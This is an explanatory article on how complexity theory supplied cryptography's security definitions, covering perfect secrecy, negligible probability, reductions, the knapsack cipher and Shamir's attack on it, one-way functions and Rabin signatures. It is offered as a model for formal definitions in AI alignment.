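# How complexity theory gave cryptography its definitions, and what might do the same for AI alignment

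## What a security definition needs, and the terms used here

Cryptography studies how to protect information and computation against an opponent. Its oldest part is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the holder of a secret key can read it. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem. Between 1976 and the late 1980s, cryptographers learned to define security in terms of complexity theory, and these definitions are now standard.

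For most of cryptography's history, a cipher counted as secure until somebody broke it. The Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter of a message by an amount set by a repeating keyword, passed for unbreakable for more than 300 years, until Charles Babbage cracked it in 1854, as Barak recounts in the textbook chapter *Cryptography*. A definition of security would have given its users something to check beforehand, but a good definition is hard to write. If a cipher counts as secure when nobody can work out the key from the ciphertext (the scrambled message), then a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged is secure. If the definition instead requires that nobody can recover the whole message, then a cipher that reveals the first ten bits and hides the rest is secure, even though those ten bits may be all the enemy wants.

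### Perfect secrecy and its price

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, closed these gaps with a definition that dates from 1945 and belongs to the theory in Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). An encryption scheme consists of three algorithms: one draws a key at random, one turns a key and a message into a ciphertext, and one turns the ciphertext back into the message. Write M for the message and C for the ciphertext. The scheme is perfectly secret if, for every probability distribution over messages, every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

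Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m].

The left side is the probability that the message was m, given the ciphertext. The right side is the probability before anyone saw the ciphertext. An eavesdropper who sees a 0.7 chance that the message is an order to attack must still put the chance at 0.7 after intercepting the ciphertext.

The one-time pad meets this definition. To encrypt a message of ℓ bits, the sender draws a key of ℓ random bits and combines the two with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. With message 1011 and key 0110, the ciphertext is 1101, and XORing it with the key restores 1011. For any message m and ciphertext c, exactly one key, m ⊕ c, turns m into c, and the sender draws that key with probability 2^-ℓ. Every message therefore produces every ciphertext with the same probability, so the ciphertext carries no information about which message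 was sent. For example, an eavesdropper who sees 1101 cannot rule out the message 0000, because the key 1101 would have produced the same ciphertext.

An equivalent definition takes the form of a security game, which is an interaction between an adversary and a challenger with a stated condition for the adversary to win. The adversary names two messages. The challenger draws a key, flips a coin to pick one of the messages, encrypts it and gives the adversary the ciphertext. The adversary wins by guessing which message was encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time, and a scheme is perfectly secret exactly when no adversary does better. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, apply this game to a small Vigenère cipher for two-letter messages, with a keyword of one or two letters, each length equally likely. The adversary names "aa" and "ab", and guesses "aa" if the two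 letters of the ciphertext are equal and "ab" otherwise. The guess is right about 52% of the time when the message was "aa" and about 98% of the time when it was "ab". This averages to 75%, so the cipher is not perfectly secret, even though the adversary never recovers the key.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. Suppose there are fewer keys. An eavesdropper who decrypts a ciphertext under every key gets at most one message per key, so some message never appears. The eavesdropper can then rule out that message, although it had a positive probability before, and this violates the definition. For keys and messages of fixed length, the key must therefore be at least as long as the message.

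This is hard in practice, because two people who want perfect secrecy must first securely exchange as much random key as they will ever have text to send. AES-128, a cipher in everyday use, protects terabytes of data with a 16-byte key, which no perfectly secret scheme can do. Soviet agencies tried to achieve perfect secrecy during the 1940s, but they struggled to produce enough key and used some of it twice. XORing two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages. The US Army's Venona project, which began in 1943, exploited this reuse to expose hundreds of agents.

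Shannon's bound, however, assumes an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. In the proof, the eavesdropper decrypts under every key, which for 128-bit keys means 2^128 decryptions. Rosulek, in *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, estimates the cost of large computations at the cloud-computing rates of October 2018. A computation of 2^50 processor cycles costs about as much as a cup of coffee. One of 2^99 cycles costs about two quadrillion dollars, roughly the value of all human economic activity since 300,000 BC, and one of 2^128 cycles would cost about half a billion times more. By 1955 the mathematician John Nash had argued, in letters to the US National Security Agency that stayed classified until 2012, that a cipher could be secure in practice if the computation that finds the key, though possible in principle, was long enough.

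Limiting the adversary's computing power is still not enough. An adversary who knows one message and its ciphertext can guess a single key at random and test it. This takes almost no time and works with probability 2^-128 when keys are 128 bits long, and no scheme with keys of that length can reduce the chance to zero. Katz and Lindell show that using short keys therefore requires relaxing Shannon's definition in two ways. The guarantee covers only adversaries with feasible running times, and it allows a very small chance of success. Complexity theory offered a way to define both "feasible" and "very small" exactly.

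### Running time, P and NP

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that a computer can carry out, and its running time is the number of basic steps it takes, as a function of the length of its input. Vadhan's *Computational Complexity* gives the schoolbook examples of adding two n-digit numbers, which takes a number of steps proportional to n, and long multiplication, which takes about n^2. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most proportional to some fixed power of n, and complexity theorists call such algorithms efficient. Trial division, which looks for a factor of an n-bit number by trying one divisor after another, can take 2^(n/2) steps. At n = 200 that is 2^100 steps, too many for any computer, while multiplying two 200-bit numbers takes a fraction of a second. Here n is the number of digits, not the number itself. Rosulek compares the difference to that between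 writing a number down and counting up to it.

P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of problems whose solutions, once somebody has found them, a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Factoring shows how far apart finding and checking may be. Barak, Kalai and colleagues (2023), in *On the works of Avi Wigderson*, use the number 1,013,883,390,263,903, which equals 32,722,259 × 30,984,517. Checking this takes one multiplication and a quick test that both factors are prime. Finding it by trial division takes some 15 million attempts, even for someone who skips the even numbers. Cleverer methods than trial division exist, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. (Quantum computers are a different matter: there is a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for them.)

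Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are equal, so that whatever is easy to check is also easy to solve. If they were equal, most cryptography would be insecure. Given a ciphertext, an eavesdropper can ask whether any key encrypts a particular message to it. Anyone can check such a key by encrypting the message again, so the question is in NP, and if P = NP the eavesdropper can answer it efficiently. Barak proves that in that case, whenever messages are more than 100 bits longer than the key, there are two messages whose encryptions the eavesdropper can tell apart with an error probability below 2^-100.

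P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), but its algebraic analogue had been settled. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that complexity theorists have seen it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The news prompted Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, to warn that a solution of P versus NP would put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk. Only a proof that P = NP could do that, and only if the algorithm behind it is fast enough to run.

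P ≠ NP would not make any cipher secure either. It is a statement about worst-case hardness, meaning that for some problems in NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, which might be very rare. A cipher needs average-case hardness, meaning difficulty on random instances, because its users draw their keys at random and need practically every key to be safe. For example, factoring a random number is a poor basis for a cipher because half of all whole numbers are even and so are trivial to find a factor of, but factoring the product of two random primes of equal length seems to be hard nearly every time. Goldreich (2008), in the lecture notes *FoC*, calls schemes with only a worst-case guarantee useless, and adds that deriving average-case hardness from worst-case hardness would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. Cryptographers therefore start from a stronger assumption, the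 existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs.

Keys have to be random, so the honest parties need algorithms that flip coins, and it would be rash to assume the adversary can't use them too. Randomised algorithms may err, but repetition makes the errors rare. Goldreich's example is a test of whether a path joins two points in a network. The algorithm starts at one point, takes a set number of random steps and reports a path if it reaches the other. It never reports a path that doesn't exist, and it misses one that does at most one time in three. The chance that twenty independent runs all miss an existing path is less than one in three billion.

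### The security parameter and negligible chances

"Polynomial" describes growth, so it has no meaning for a single fixed key length. Cryptographers therefore define a scheme for every value of a number n, called the security parameter, which you can usually think of as the key length. They measure the running times of all parties and the adversary's chance of success as functions of n. An efficient adversary is any randomised algorithm whose running time stays below some polynomial in n.

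Katz and Lindell illustrate the effect of the parameter n with an invented scheme. Its honest users need 10^6 × n^2 processor cycles, and an adversary who spends 10^8 × n^4 cycles breaks it with probability at most 2^(-n/2). On 2 GHz computers with n = 80, the users wait 3.2 seconds, and the adversary works for about three weeks for a chance of at most 2^-40. Faster computers help the users, even though the adversary has them too. If everyone's computer is four times as fast, the users can double n to 160 and still wait 3.2 seconds, while the adversary has to work for more than 13 weeks for a chance of at most 2^-80.

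The tolerable chance of failure also has to be a function of n. A function f is negligible if, for every polynomial p, there is a point beyond which f(n) is always smaller than 1/p(n). Both 2^-n and 2^(-√n) are negligible, but 1/n^5 is not, because it never falls below 1/n^6. The definition doesn't specify how soon a negligible function must become small. For example, 2^-n drops below 1/n^5 at n = 23, but 2^(-√n) does so only at around n = 3,500. For a key of a particular size, users need explicit numbers of steps and probabilities, known as concrete security, and critics of the asymptotic definitions have stressed this need.

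These two notions are useful because they fit together well. If each attempt has a negligible chance of success, an efficient adversary's overall chance stays negligible even with repeated attempts, because a polynomial times a negligible function is again negligible. For any negligible f and polynomials p and q, the product p × q is also a polynomial, so f(n) eventually falls below 1/(p(n) × q(n)), which means that p(n) × f(n) eventually falls below 1/q(n). If a definition instead tolerated a fixed chance of one in a million, an adversary who made a million independent attempts would succeed with a probability of about 63%.

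Suppose the key length n is 128, each try succeeds with probability 2^-128, and the adversary gets n^10 tries, which is a generous polynomial. That is (2^7)^10 = 2^70 tries. The chance that at least one succeeds is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2^70 × 2^-128 = 2^-58, or about one in 300 million billion. Even if each try took only one cycle, which is impossibly few, the attempt would cost some four million dollars at Rosulek's prices. Doubling the key length to 256 bits raises the number of tries to 2^80 but lowers the bound on the total chance of success to 2^-176. MIT's lecture notes on computational secrecy give the intuition that, to a polynomial-time algorithm, an event of negligible probability looks as if it never happened.

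Polynomial time has a matching property, since efficient programs can call efficient programs and stay efficient. Suppose a program runs for n^3 steps and at every step calls a subroutine that takes m^2 steps on an input of length m. In n^3 steps the program cannot write an input longer than n^3, so each call takes at most n^6 steps and all the calls together take at most n^9, which is slow but still polynomial. Quadratic time lacks this property, because n^2 calls of n^2 steps each take n^4 steps. Katz and Lindell concede that the standard choices are to some extent arbitrary and that a reasonable theory could start from others. The advantage of polynomial time and negligible probability is that proofs can combine pieces that meet these definitions and the result will still meet them. Polynomial time also lets the theorist leave the machine unspecified, because all reasonable models of an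 ordinary computer can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown.

### Reductions

Nobody has proved that breaking a practical cipher takes more than polynomial time, and nobody expects a proof soon, because it would imply P ≠ NP. Cryptographers instead prove relations between two problems. In complexity theory, problem A reduces to problem B if a fast method for B would give a fast method for A. Vadhan's example reduces testing whether a number is prime to factoring it. A factoring machine given 91 returns 7 × 13, which shows that 91 is not prime, and given 97 it returns 97, which shows that 97 is prime. So factoring is at least as hard as testing for primes.

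Fast tests for primes exist, so that reduction is no evidence that factoring is hard. A cryptographer wants a reduction from a problem everybody believes is hard to the task of breaking the scheme. This reduction is a procedure that uses any successful attack as a component in an algorithm for the hard problem. If the hard problem has no efficient algorithm, the scheme has no efficient attack. Wigderson (2008), in *Brief History of the Foundations of Cryptography*, describes the field's typical theorem in these terms, and values it because it turns a confusing contest among several parties into one clean question about the difficulty of a single function.

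The arithmetic of polynomials and negligible functions also simplifies reductions, which usually produce an algorithm that is slower than the attack and succeeds less often. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 1/n^3, and the reduction runs it n^2 times to get a factoring algorithm that succeeds with probability 1/n^5. The factoring algorithm still runs in polynomial time and its chance of success is still not negligible, so it contradicts the assumption that factoring is hard. Without this tolerance for polynomial losses, every proof would have to track exactly how much speed and success probability its reduction loses.

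A reduction leaves open whether the underlying problem is hard. Goldwasser, in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, calls such results proofs of secure design and sees a benefit in either outcome. If breaking a system is as hard as factoring, then either the system is secure or someone breaks it and mathematicians gain a fast factoring algorithm. Conjectures about hardness do fail, though. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a result that Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*. The hypothesis held that a standard NP problem, satisfying a list of logical constraints, takes exponential time in the worst case. P ≠ NP remains a conjecture, because an algorithm can take less than exponential time and still be slower than every polynomial.

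### Four ingredients

Put together, these notions give modern security definitions a common form: a scheme is secure if every efficient adversary, in a game with a stated winning condition, wins with at most negligible probability. (Where a blind guess already wins half the time, as in the game above, the negligible part is what the adversary may gain over one half.) A definition of this form, together with the reductions that make it useful, has four ingredients:

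1. a class of adversaries or systems that the claim covers, here all randomised polynomial-time algorithms;
2. a threshold of tolerable failure, here a negligible probability;
3. a mathematically stated winning condition, such as guessing which of two messages the challenger encrypted;
4. base assumptions to which other claims reduce, such as the hardness of factoring.

The list is this reference's reading of what complexity theory supplied, and cryptographers do not use it as a checklist. Katz and Lindell, for instance, split a definition into two parts, what counts as a break and how powerful the adversary is. The longer list makes it easier to see that complexity theory supplied some parts more fully than others. It provided polynomial time, hard problems and the technique of reduction more or less ready-made. It also gave cryptographers a language of algorithms and probabilities for writing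 the winning condition, but they had to work out for themselves what counts as leaking a secret or forging a signature.

Alignment is the property that an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend, including in situations unlike those of its training. People look to cryptography because developers can test a system only in the situations they think of. Wigderson makes a similar remark about security, where an adversary's moves are unexpected, so the field can test little and must rely on clear models and theorems. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) draw the parallel explicitly in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They write that early ciphers rested on heuristic arguments and lasted until the next attack, that complexity theory then made formal definitions and proofs by reduction possible, and that language models need definitions of the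 same kind. Researchers disagree about whether alignment lacks a formal language. A mathematical substrate, as the term is used here, is existing mathematics in which a field can state its definitions and prove theorems about them. Several bodies of mathematics are candidates for alignment. To do for alignment what complexity theory did for cryptography, a substrate would have to provide all four ingredients, or at least make it possible to write them down.

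## The knapsack cipher and one-way functions

Before 1976, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, for example by sending it with a courier. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) proposed a way for strangers to talk privately over a public line. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and keeps secret a second key, which is needed to decrypt them. No such public-key system can be perfectly secret, because the public key determines the secret one, and an adversary with unlimited time could find it by searching. Security must therefore depend on how long the search takes, so Diffie and Hellman turned to complexity theory.

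Diffie and Hellman were looking for functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. One use for such a function f is a login system that does not store passwords. When a user chooses a password PW, the computer stores f(PW). At each login it applies f to whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. They wanted computing f to take at most a million instructions and reversing it to take at least 10^30, so that a thief who copied the stored values could not use them to log in.

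In 1972 Richard Karp had identified 21 problems that looked hard enough. They are NP-complete, meaning that they are in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Diffie and Hellman picked the knapsack problem from this list. Given n whole numbers, called weights, and a total s, the task is to find a subset of the weights that adds up to s. Adding up a chosen subset takes at most n additions, but there are 2^n subsets to search.

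They also pointed out a weakness in this plan. NP-completeness is evidence only that some knapsacks are hard. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, for example, the solution is s written in binary. With 100 weights of 32 bits, a total has at most 39 bits, so many subsets share each total and about 2^38 guesses are enough to find one. Diffie and Hellman thought that random weights below 2^n would almost always give a hard problem, but had no proof.

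### The Merkle–Hellman cipher

A hard knapsack can't serve as a cipher by itself, because the intended receiver can't solve it either. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a way to fix this, in which the receiver starts with an easy knapsack and disguises it. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* describes the method in detail.

A knapsack is easy if each weight is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. Take the secret weights 2, 3, 7, 14 and 30, which add up to 56. The receiver also picks a secret modulus larger than that sum, say 61, and a secret multiplier that has no factor in common with it, say 17. To disguise a weight, the receiver multiplies it by 17 and keeps the remainder after division by 61. For example, 7 × 17 = 119, which leaves 58. The five results are the public key:

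34, 51, 58, 55, 22.

(In the full scheme the receiver also shuffles their order.)

To encrypt the message 10110, the sender adds up the public weights in the positions that hold a 1. This gives 34 + 58 + 55 = 147, which the sender transmits. The receiver knows that multiplying by 18 undoes multiplying by 17, since 17 × 18 = 306, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 61. So the receiver computes 147 × 18 = 2,646, which leaves remainder 23, and then writes 23 as a sum of the secret weights. The largest weight, 30, is too big. The next, 14, must be in the sum, because the smaller weights add up to only 12. That leaves 9, which must include 7 for the same reason, and the remaining 2 is the first weight. The sum uses the first, third and fourth weights, so the message is 10110.

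An eavesdropper sees 147 and five weights in no apparent order. Real keys would have had about 100 weights, each about 200 bits long. At that size, the cipher could run more than 100 times as fast as RSA, a rival public-key cipher related to factoring.

### Shamir's attack

In the spring of 1982 Adi Shamir announced a polynomial-time attack. Write a for a public weight, b for the secret weight behind it, M for the modulus and U for the number that undoes the multiplier (18 in the example). Since a × U leaves remainder b on division by M, there is a whole number k with aU − kM = b. Dividing by aM gives

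U/M − k/a = b/(aM).

When b is small, the right side is tiny, so the fractions k/a for the smallest secret weights all lie very close to the same number, U/M. In the example, U/M is 18/61 (about 0.295), and the five fractions are 10/34 (about 0.294), 15/51 (0.294), 17/58 (0.293), 16/55 (0.291) and 6/22 (0.273).

The adversary knows each a but not the matching k. In a key of realistic size, though, several such fractions so rarely lie this close together that their closeness nearly always determines the values of k. Finding these values means solving a few inequalities in whole numbers, and Hendrik Lenstra had recently shown that this takes polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed. Five unknowns are enough, and although the adversary doesn't know which public weights correspond to the five smallest secret ones, trying all of the about n^5 possibilities still takes polynomial time.

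The adversary can decrypt with any ratio close enough to U/M, so they don't need to recover the receiver's own secrets. In the example, 23/78 is close enough. Multiplying the public weights by 23 and keeping the remainders after division by 78 gives 2, 3, 8, 17 and 38, which is again an easy knapsack. The same steps turn the ciphertext 147 into 27, which is 17 + 8 + 2, so the message is 10110.

In *Performance Analysis of Shamir’s Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*, Lagarias proved that a variant of the attack fails on at most a fraction of keys proportional to 1/n. Merkle and Hellman had also proposed disguising the weights several times, and Ernest Brickell soon broke that version too.

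### Why NP-completeness was no protection

In August 1982 *Scientific American* reported that Shamir had found a fast solution to the knapsack problem. Lenstra corrected the report in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*, explaining that Shamir had solved only knapsacks with the hidden structure that the cipher needs, and that the general problem looked as intractable as before. The receiver must have a secret shortcut, which restricts the keys to a small, special family of knapsacks. The NP-completeness of the general problem is no evidence that this family is hard. Odlyzko describes two other attacks that work even on knapsacks without hidden structure when the weights are very large.

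Theorists already had reasons to doubt that NP-hardness and security go together. (A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for all of NP.) Gilles Brassard proved in 1979 that breaking a certain kind of cipher can be NP-hard only if NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that anyone can check. Each ciphertext in such a cipher has only one decryption, so revealing the message and letting others encrypt it again proves whether its first bit is 0 or 1. The question "Is the first bit 1?" therefore has a short proof for either answer. If that question were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have short proofs for both answers. For example, every knapsack without a solution would have a short proof that it has none, which most complexity theorists doubt.

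This argument does not carry over to all public-key ciphers. An attack has to be correct only on genuine keys and ciphertexts, and it may output anything on other inputs. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi conjectured in 1980 that a problem of this partial kind cannot be NP-hard if both answers have short proofs on the genuine inputs. Even, Selman and Yacobi found a counterexample in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (1984). The task is to tell which of two lists of logical constraints has a solution, given that exactly one does. The solution is a short proof of the correct answer, yet the problem is NP-hard. So public-key ciphers that are NP-hard to break may exist.

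NP-hardness would not make knapsack ciphers secure. Abraham Lempel showed that one such cipher is almost always easy to crack, even though breaking it is NP-hard in the worst case. In *On the Cryptocomplexity of Knapsack Systems*, Shamir concluded that cryptography needed a complexity theory that was "less worst-case oriented".

Deriving average-case hardness from NP-hardness looks difficult too. Akavia, Goldreich and colleagues (2006), in *On Basing One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness*, studied reductions from NP to inverting a function on random inputs. If such a reduction fixes all its questions to the inverter in advance, then every "no" answer to an NP problem can be proved to a checker with a short reply to a random challenge. Theorists think this is nearly as unlikely as NP = coNP. Complexity theory had given cryptographers many hard problems, but its usual definition of "hard" didn't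 suit their purposes, so they needed their own.

### The definition of a one-way function

Goldwasser gives the standard definition. A function f from bit strings to bit strings is one-way if

1. an efficient algorithm computes f(x) from x, and
2. for every efficient adversary A and every c > 0 there is an n₀ such that, for all n > n₀, Pr[f(A(1^n, f(x))) = f(x)] ≤ 1/n^c.

The probability is over a uniformly random n-bit string x and A's own coin flips.

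The definition fixes the function before the adversary, so a single f has to resist every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet. The condition on c and n₀ means that A's chance of success is negligible. Because n₀ can depend on both A and c, a function may be easy to invert on 512-bit inputs and still be one-way.

This definition captures average-case hardness because x is chosen at random. Diffie and Hellman's informal version instead required that "almost all" outputs be hard to invert, but a function can meet that requirement and still often be easy to invert when x is random. For example, if g is a one-to-one one-way function, f(x) could be 0 when the first bit of x is 0, and g of the remaining bits otherwise. Nearly all outputs of f are hard to invert, but half of all inputs lead to the output 0, which anyone can invert.

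The adversary A wins by finding any input that f maps to f(x), not necessarily x itself. If only x counted, the constant function f(x) = 0 would be one-way, because its output contains no information about x. A also receives 1^n, a string of n ones, so that it has enough time to write down an answer. Without it, the function that outputs the length of x in binary would be one-way, because its output has only about log n bits, and an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in log n cannot write out n bits.

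### From weakly one-way to one-way

Multiplication is the most familiar candidate. Let f(x, y) = x × y for two random n-bit numbers, and let the adversary win by finding any two factors greater than 1. This f is not one-way, because the product is even three times out of four, and then 2 and half the product are a correct answer. But about one n-bit number in 0.7n is prime, so both numbers are prime with probability about 2/n², and no known algorithm for an ordinary computer factors those products efficiently. If factoring them is hard, every efficient adversary fails with probability at least 1/n² for large n. A function is called weakly one-way if, for large n, every efficient adversary fails with probability at least one over some fixed polynomial in n.

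Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how to turn any weakly one-way function f into a one-way function F by running many copies of f. Let F take n³ separate inputs and output f of each, so that inverting F requires inverting every copy. If an adversary attacks the copies one at a time and fails on each with probability at least 1/n², its chance of inverting them all is at most (1 − 1/n²)^(n³), or about e^(-n). For n = 100, that is a million copies and a chance below 10^-43.

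This calculation isn't yet a proof, because a cleverer adversary might attack the copies together and tend to succeed on all of them or none. The proof is a reduction. Suppose A inverts F with a probability ε that is not negligible. To invert a single value f(x), put it in one of the m positions, fill the others with values of f on random inputs, and run A. Repeat this many times for every position. Call x bad if, whichever position f(x) is in, A succeeds with probability below ε/(2m). The probability that the list contains a bad input and A succeeds is at most m × ε/(2m) = ε/2. So with probability at least ε/2, the list has no bad input and A succeeds. If a fraction 1/(2n²) or more of all inputs were bad, lists with no bad input would occur with probability at most about e^(-n/2), which is too small. So fewer than 1/(2n²) of the inputs are bad, and on the others polynomially many repetitions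 almost certainly invert f. The failure rate is then below 1/n², which contradicts the assumption about f.

The construction makes inputs to F very long (200 million bits when n = 100), but it shows that a small, dependable amount of hardness is enough to build on.

### The least that cryptography needs

In 1989, Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in *One-way functions are essential for complexity based cryptography* that most complexity-based cryptography is impossible without one-way functions. In a digital signature scheme, for example, the signer feeds random bits r into an algorithm that returns a secret signing key and a public key for checking signatures. The function from r to the public key has to be one-way. Otherwise a forger could find random bits that lead to the same public key and run the algorithm on them to get a working signing key. Diffie and Hellman had similarly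 observed that if an adversary can't find a cipher's key from a message and its ciphertext, then encrypting one fixed message gives a one-way function of the key.

According to Goldreich's *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography*, digital signatures and encryption with a shared secret key each exist if and only if one-way functions do. Public-key encryption seems to need a stronger assumption, because the receiver needs a secret shortcut for inverting the function.

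Factoring is only one candidate for a one-way function, and a fast factoring algorithm would not settle whether the others are one-way. Cryptographers therefore wanted a single problem whose hardness determines whether any one-way function exists. In 1985, Leonid Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is, but it was very artificial (Quanta Magazine, *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography*). Liu and Pass found a natural problem with this property in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020).

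The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a thousand nines, but most strings of a thousand digits have no program much shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can compute this quantity for every string, because the shortest program may run for an extremely long time. Liu and Pass used a time-bounded version, K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. They proved that, for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, no efficient algorithm computes K^t correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings.

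If K^t is mildly hard to compute, we can build a one-way function from it. Let f take a length ℓ and a string, run the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, and output ℓ together with whatever the program prints. Anyone who can invert f can compute K^t(x) by running the inverter on x with length 1, then length 2, and so on until it returns a program that prints x. An inverter that rarely fails on f's outputs also rarely fails on random strings, because every string has a program barely longer than itself, and so f produces each string not much less often than a uniform random draw would. If K^t is mildly hard, f must therefore be weakly one-way, and Yao's construction turns any weakly one-way function into a strongly one-way function.

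The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. A generator stretches a short random string into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. A short program can produce the generator's output, which is almost never true of a random string, so computing K^t would distinguish the two. But an algorithm for K^t might make all its errors on the generator's outputs, so Liu and Pass had to design a generator whose outputs are spread too widely for this to happen.

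The theorem connects two beliefs that researchers had held for separate reasons, so evidence for either now supports both. It leaves open whether K^t is hard.

### What remains unproved

If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every function f that is easy to compute is also easy to invert. Given y, an efficient algorithm could decide whether some x that starts with 0 satisfies f(x) = y, since that question is in NP. Repeating the question for each further bit, with the earlier bits fixed, produces a complete x. A proof that one-way functions exist would therefore settle P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof.

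The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP don't supply one-way functions either. They concern the permanent, whose formula is the determinant's with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The new proofs establish that polynomially many additions and multiplications, which are enough to compute the determinant of an n × n matrix, are not enough for the permanent.

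This result covers only computations that use additions and multiplications, whereas an adversary can also inspect individual bits and choose the next step based on them. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that algebraic computations could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so VP ≠ VNP does not imply even the corresponding statement about ordinary circuits. A one-way function must also be easy to compute, so that its user can pick x, compute f(x), and have a hard puzzle together with its solution. Someone who writes down a random matrix does not get its permanent along with it.

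The same gap separates P ≠ NP from cryptography. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) gave the name Pessiland to a possible world in which some NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. People in Pessiland can easily generate hard puzzles, but they can't generate them along with their solutions, so the puzzles are useless for keeping secrets.

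Goldwasser recalls that in 1976 researchers had high hopes of resolving P versus NP quickly and, with it, finding a method for proving how many steps it takes to break a cipher. No one has found such a method, but the definition of a one-way function is exact whether or not any such function exists, and a reduction from inverting f to breaking a scheme is valid even if f turns out to be easy to invert. Shamir's attack broke the knapsack cipher, but it would not have affected a theorem that begins "if one-way functions exist".

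## Rabin's signature scheme and the first security reduction

The first theorem to link the security of a public-key scheme to a hard problem dates from 1979 and concerns digital signatures. A signer makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Diffie and Hellman had suggested making signatures with a trapdoor function f, a one-way function that its owner can invert using a secret. The owner signs a message m by finding a number s with f(s) = m, and others check the signature by computing f(s) and comparing the result with m.

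RSA supplied a function of this kind in 1978. Its public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who factors N can forge signatures. RSA's inventors conjectured that a forger has to factor N but, according to Stony Brook University's *A public key system as hard as factoring*, wrote that they could not prove it. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, replaced their function with one for which he could prove that forging signatures is as hard as factoring N.

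### Signing with square roots

Rabin's function is essentially squaring. The signer picks two large primes p and q and publishes N = pq. In the simplest version of the scheme, a message is a number m below N, and a signature on it is a square root of m modulo N. This is a number s whose square leaves remainder m when divided by N.

When N = 77 = 7 × 11, the signatures on the message 4 are its four square roots modulo 77, which are 2, 9, 68 and 75. For example, 9 is a signature because 9² = 81 = 77 + 4. A number is a square root of 4 modulo 77 exactly when it is one modulo both 7 and 11. The roots modulo 7 are 2 and 5, the roots modulo 11 are 2 and 9, and each of the four combinations corresponds to one number below 77. The four roots form two pairs of opposites, since 75 = 77 − 2 and 68 = 77 − 9.

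A signer who knows the primes can find a root quickly. If a prime has the form 4k − 1, as 7 and 11 do, then m^k is a root of m modulo that prime, provided m has one. For m = 4, this gives 4² = 16, which leaves 2 on division by 7, and 4³ = 64, which leaves 9 on division by 11. The only number below 77 with these two remainders is 9, so this signer's signature on 4 is 9. (Only about a quarter of all numbers have a root modulo N. If m has none, the signer changes a few bits of the message until it does.)

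### From roots to factors

Suppose a forger has a program that finds a root of any square modulo N, by whatever method. Rabin's reduction uses this program to factor N:

1. Pick a random number x below N and compute y, the remainder of x² on division by N.
2. Run the program on y, and call its answer z.
3. Compute the greatest common divisor of z − x and N.

Since x² and z² leave the same remainder, N divides z² − x², which equals (z − x)(z + x). If z is neither x nor N − x, then N divides neither bracket alone, so p divides one and q the other. The greatest common divisor (gcd) in step 3 is then p or q, and Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly without factoring anything. With N = 77 and x = 2, the program receives 4. If it returns 9, then gcd(9 − 2, 77) = 7. If it returns 68, then gcd(68 − 2, 77) = 11. The other possible answers, 2 and 75, don't reveal a factor.

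The program can't systematically return useless answers, because its only input is y and each of y's four roots is equally likely to be x. Whichever root it returns, the chance of getting a factor is one half. After 20 rounds, the chance of still having no factor is below one in a million. Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, recommend thinking of the adversary as a computer program rather than a person, so that nobody wonders whether it might refuse to cooperate.

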